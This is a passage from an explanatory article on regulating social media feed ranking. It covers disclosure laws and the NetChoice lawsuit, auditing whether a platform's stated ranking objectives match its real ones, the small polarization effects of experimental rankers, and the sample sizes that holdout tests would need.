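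Requiring disclosure is less intrusive, but it can also be challenged in court. A 2024 Minnesota law, similar to what *Better Feeds* proposes, requires platforms to disclose how they weigh quality and users' explicit preferences against engagement, and to report experiments on more than 1,000 users. The trade association NetChoice sued in June 2025 (Law360, *NetChoice v. Ellison*, 2025), arguing that the law "weaponizes transparency to compel speech" (quoted in MLex, *Litigation over the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*).

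### Checking what a company says it optimizes

A company could publish one set of team metrics and use another. It could also neglect the holdout group's software to make the current product look better by comparison. *Better Feeds* anticipates both tricks and therefore recommends independent audits of the metrics and the tests.

An auditor with access to a platform's records could take a random sample of feeds, recompute each post's score from the stated formula, and check whether the order matched. This would catch misreported weights, but not harmful side effects of accurately reported ones. The auditor could also compare the changes a team launched with the ones it rejected. If a team says it values satisfaction but rejects every change that raises satisfaction and lowers time spent, the auditor can conclude that its real objective is time spent.

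### Whether small effects are worth the trouble

Critics could fairly ask why a government should interfere with feeds to move the average person's polarization by one percentile. One-off exercises can reduce hostility between parties by an average of 5.4 degrees, more than three times the Challenge's result. But those effects fade, and someone has to persuade people to take part, while a platform could keep a new ranking in place for everyone.

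Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted their rankers, because the rankers would reach phones, people would share fewer divisive posts, and creators would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. Creators might also learn to fake the qualities the rankers reward. Some of the team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps, which could show what happens when people use such rankers outside an experiment.

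Forcing a platform to adopt a particular ranker would be a large intervention for a small and uncertain benefit. Requiring tests would be much less burdensome, at least for big companies, many of which already keep holdout groups.

A platform would need about 17,400 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations with a single survey. If one person in 20 replied, the network with 40 million users would have to send the survey to about 350,000 people in each group, so each group would be just under 1 percent of its users. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce that number. A forum with 10,000 members could not detect so small an effect, which is a good reason to exempt it from the tests. It could still write down what its feed optimizes.
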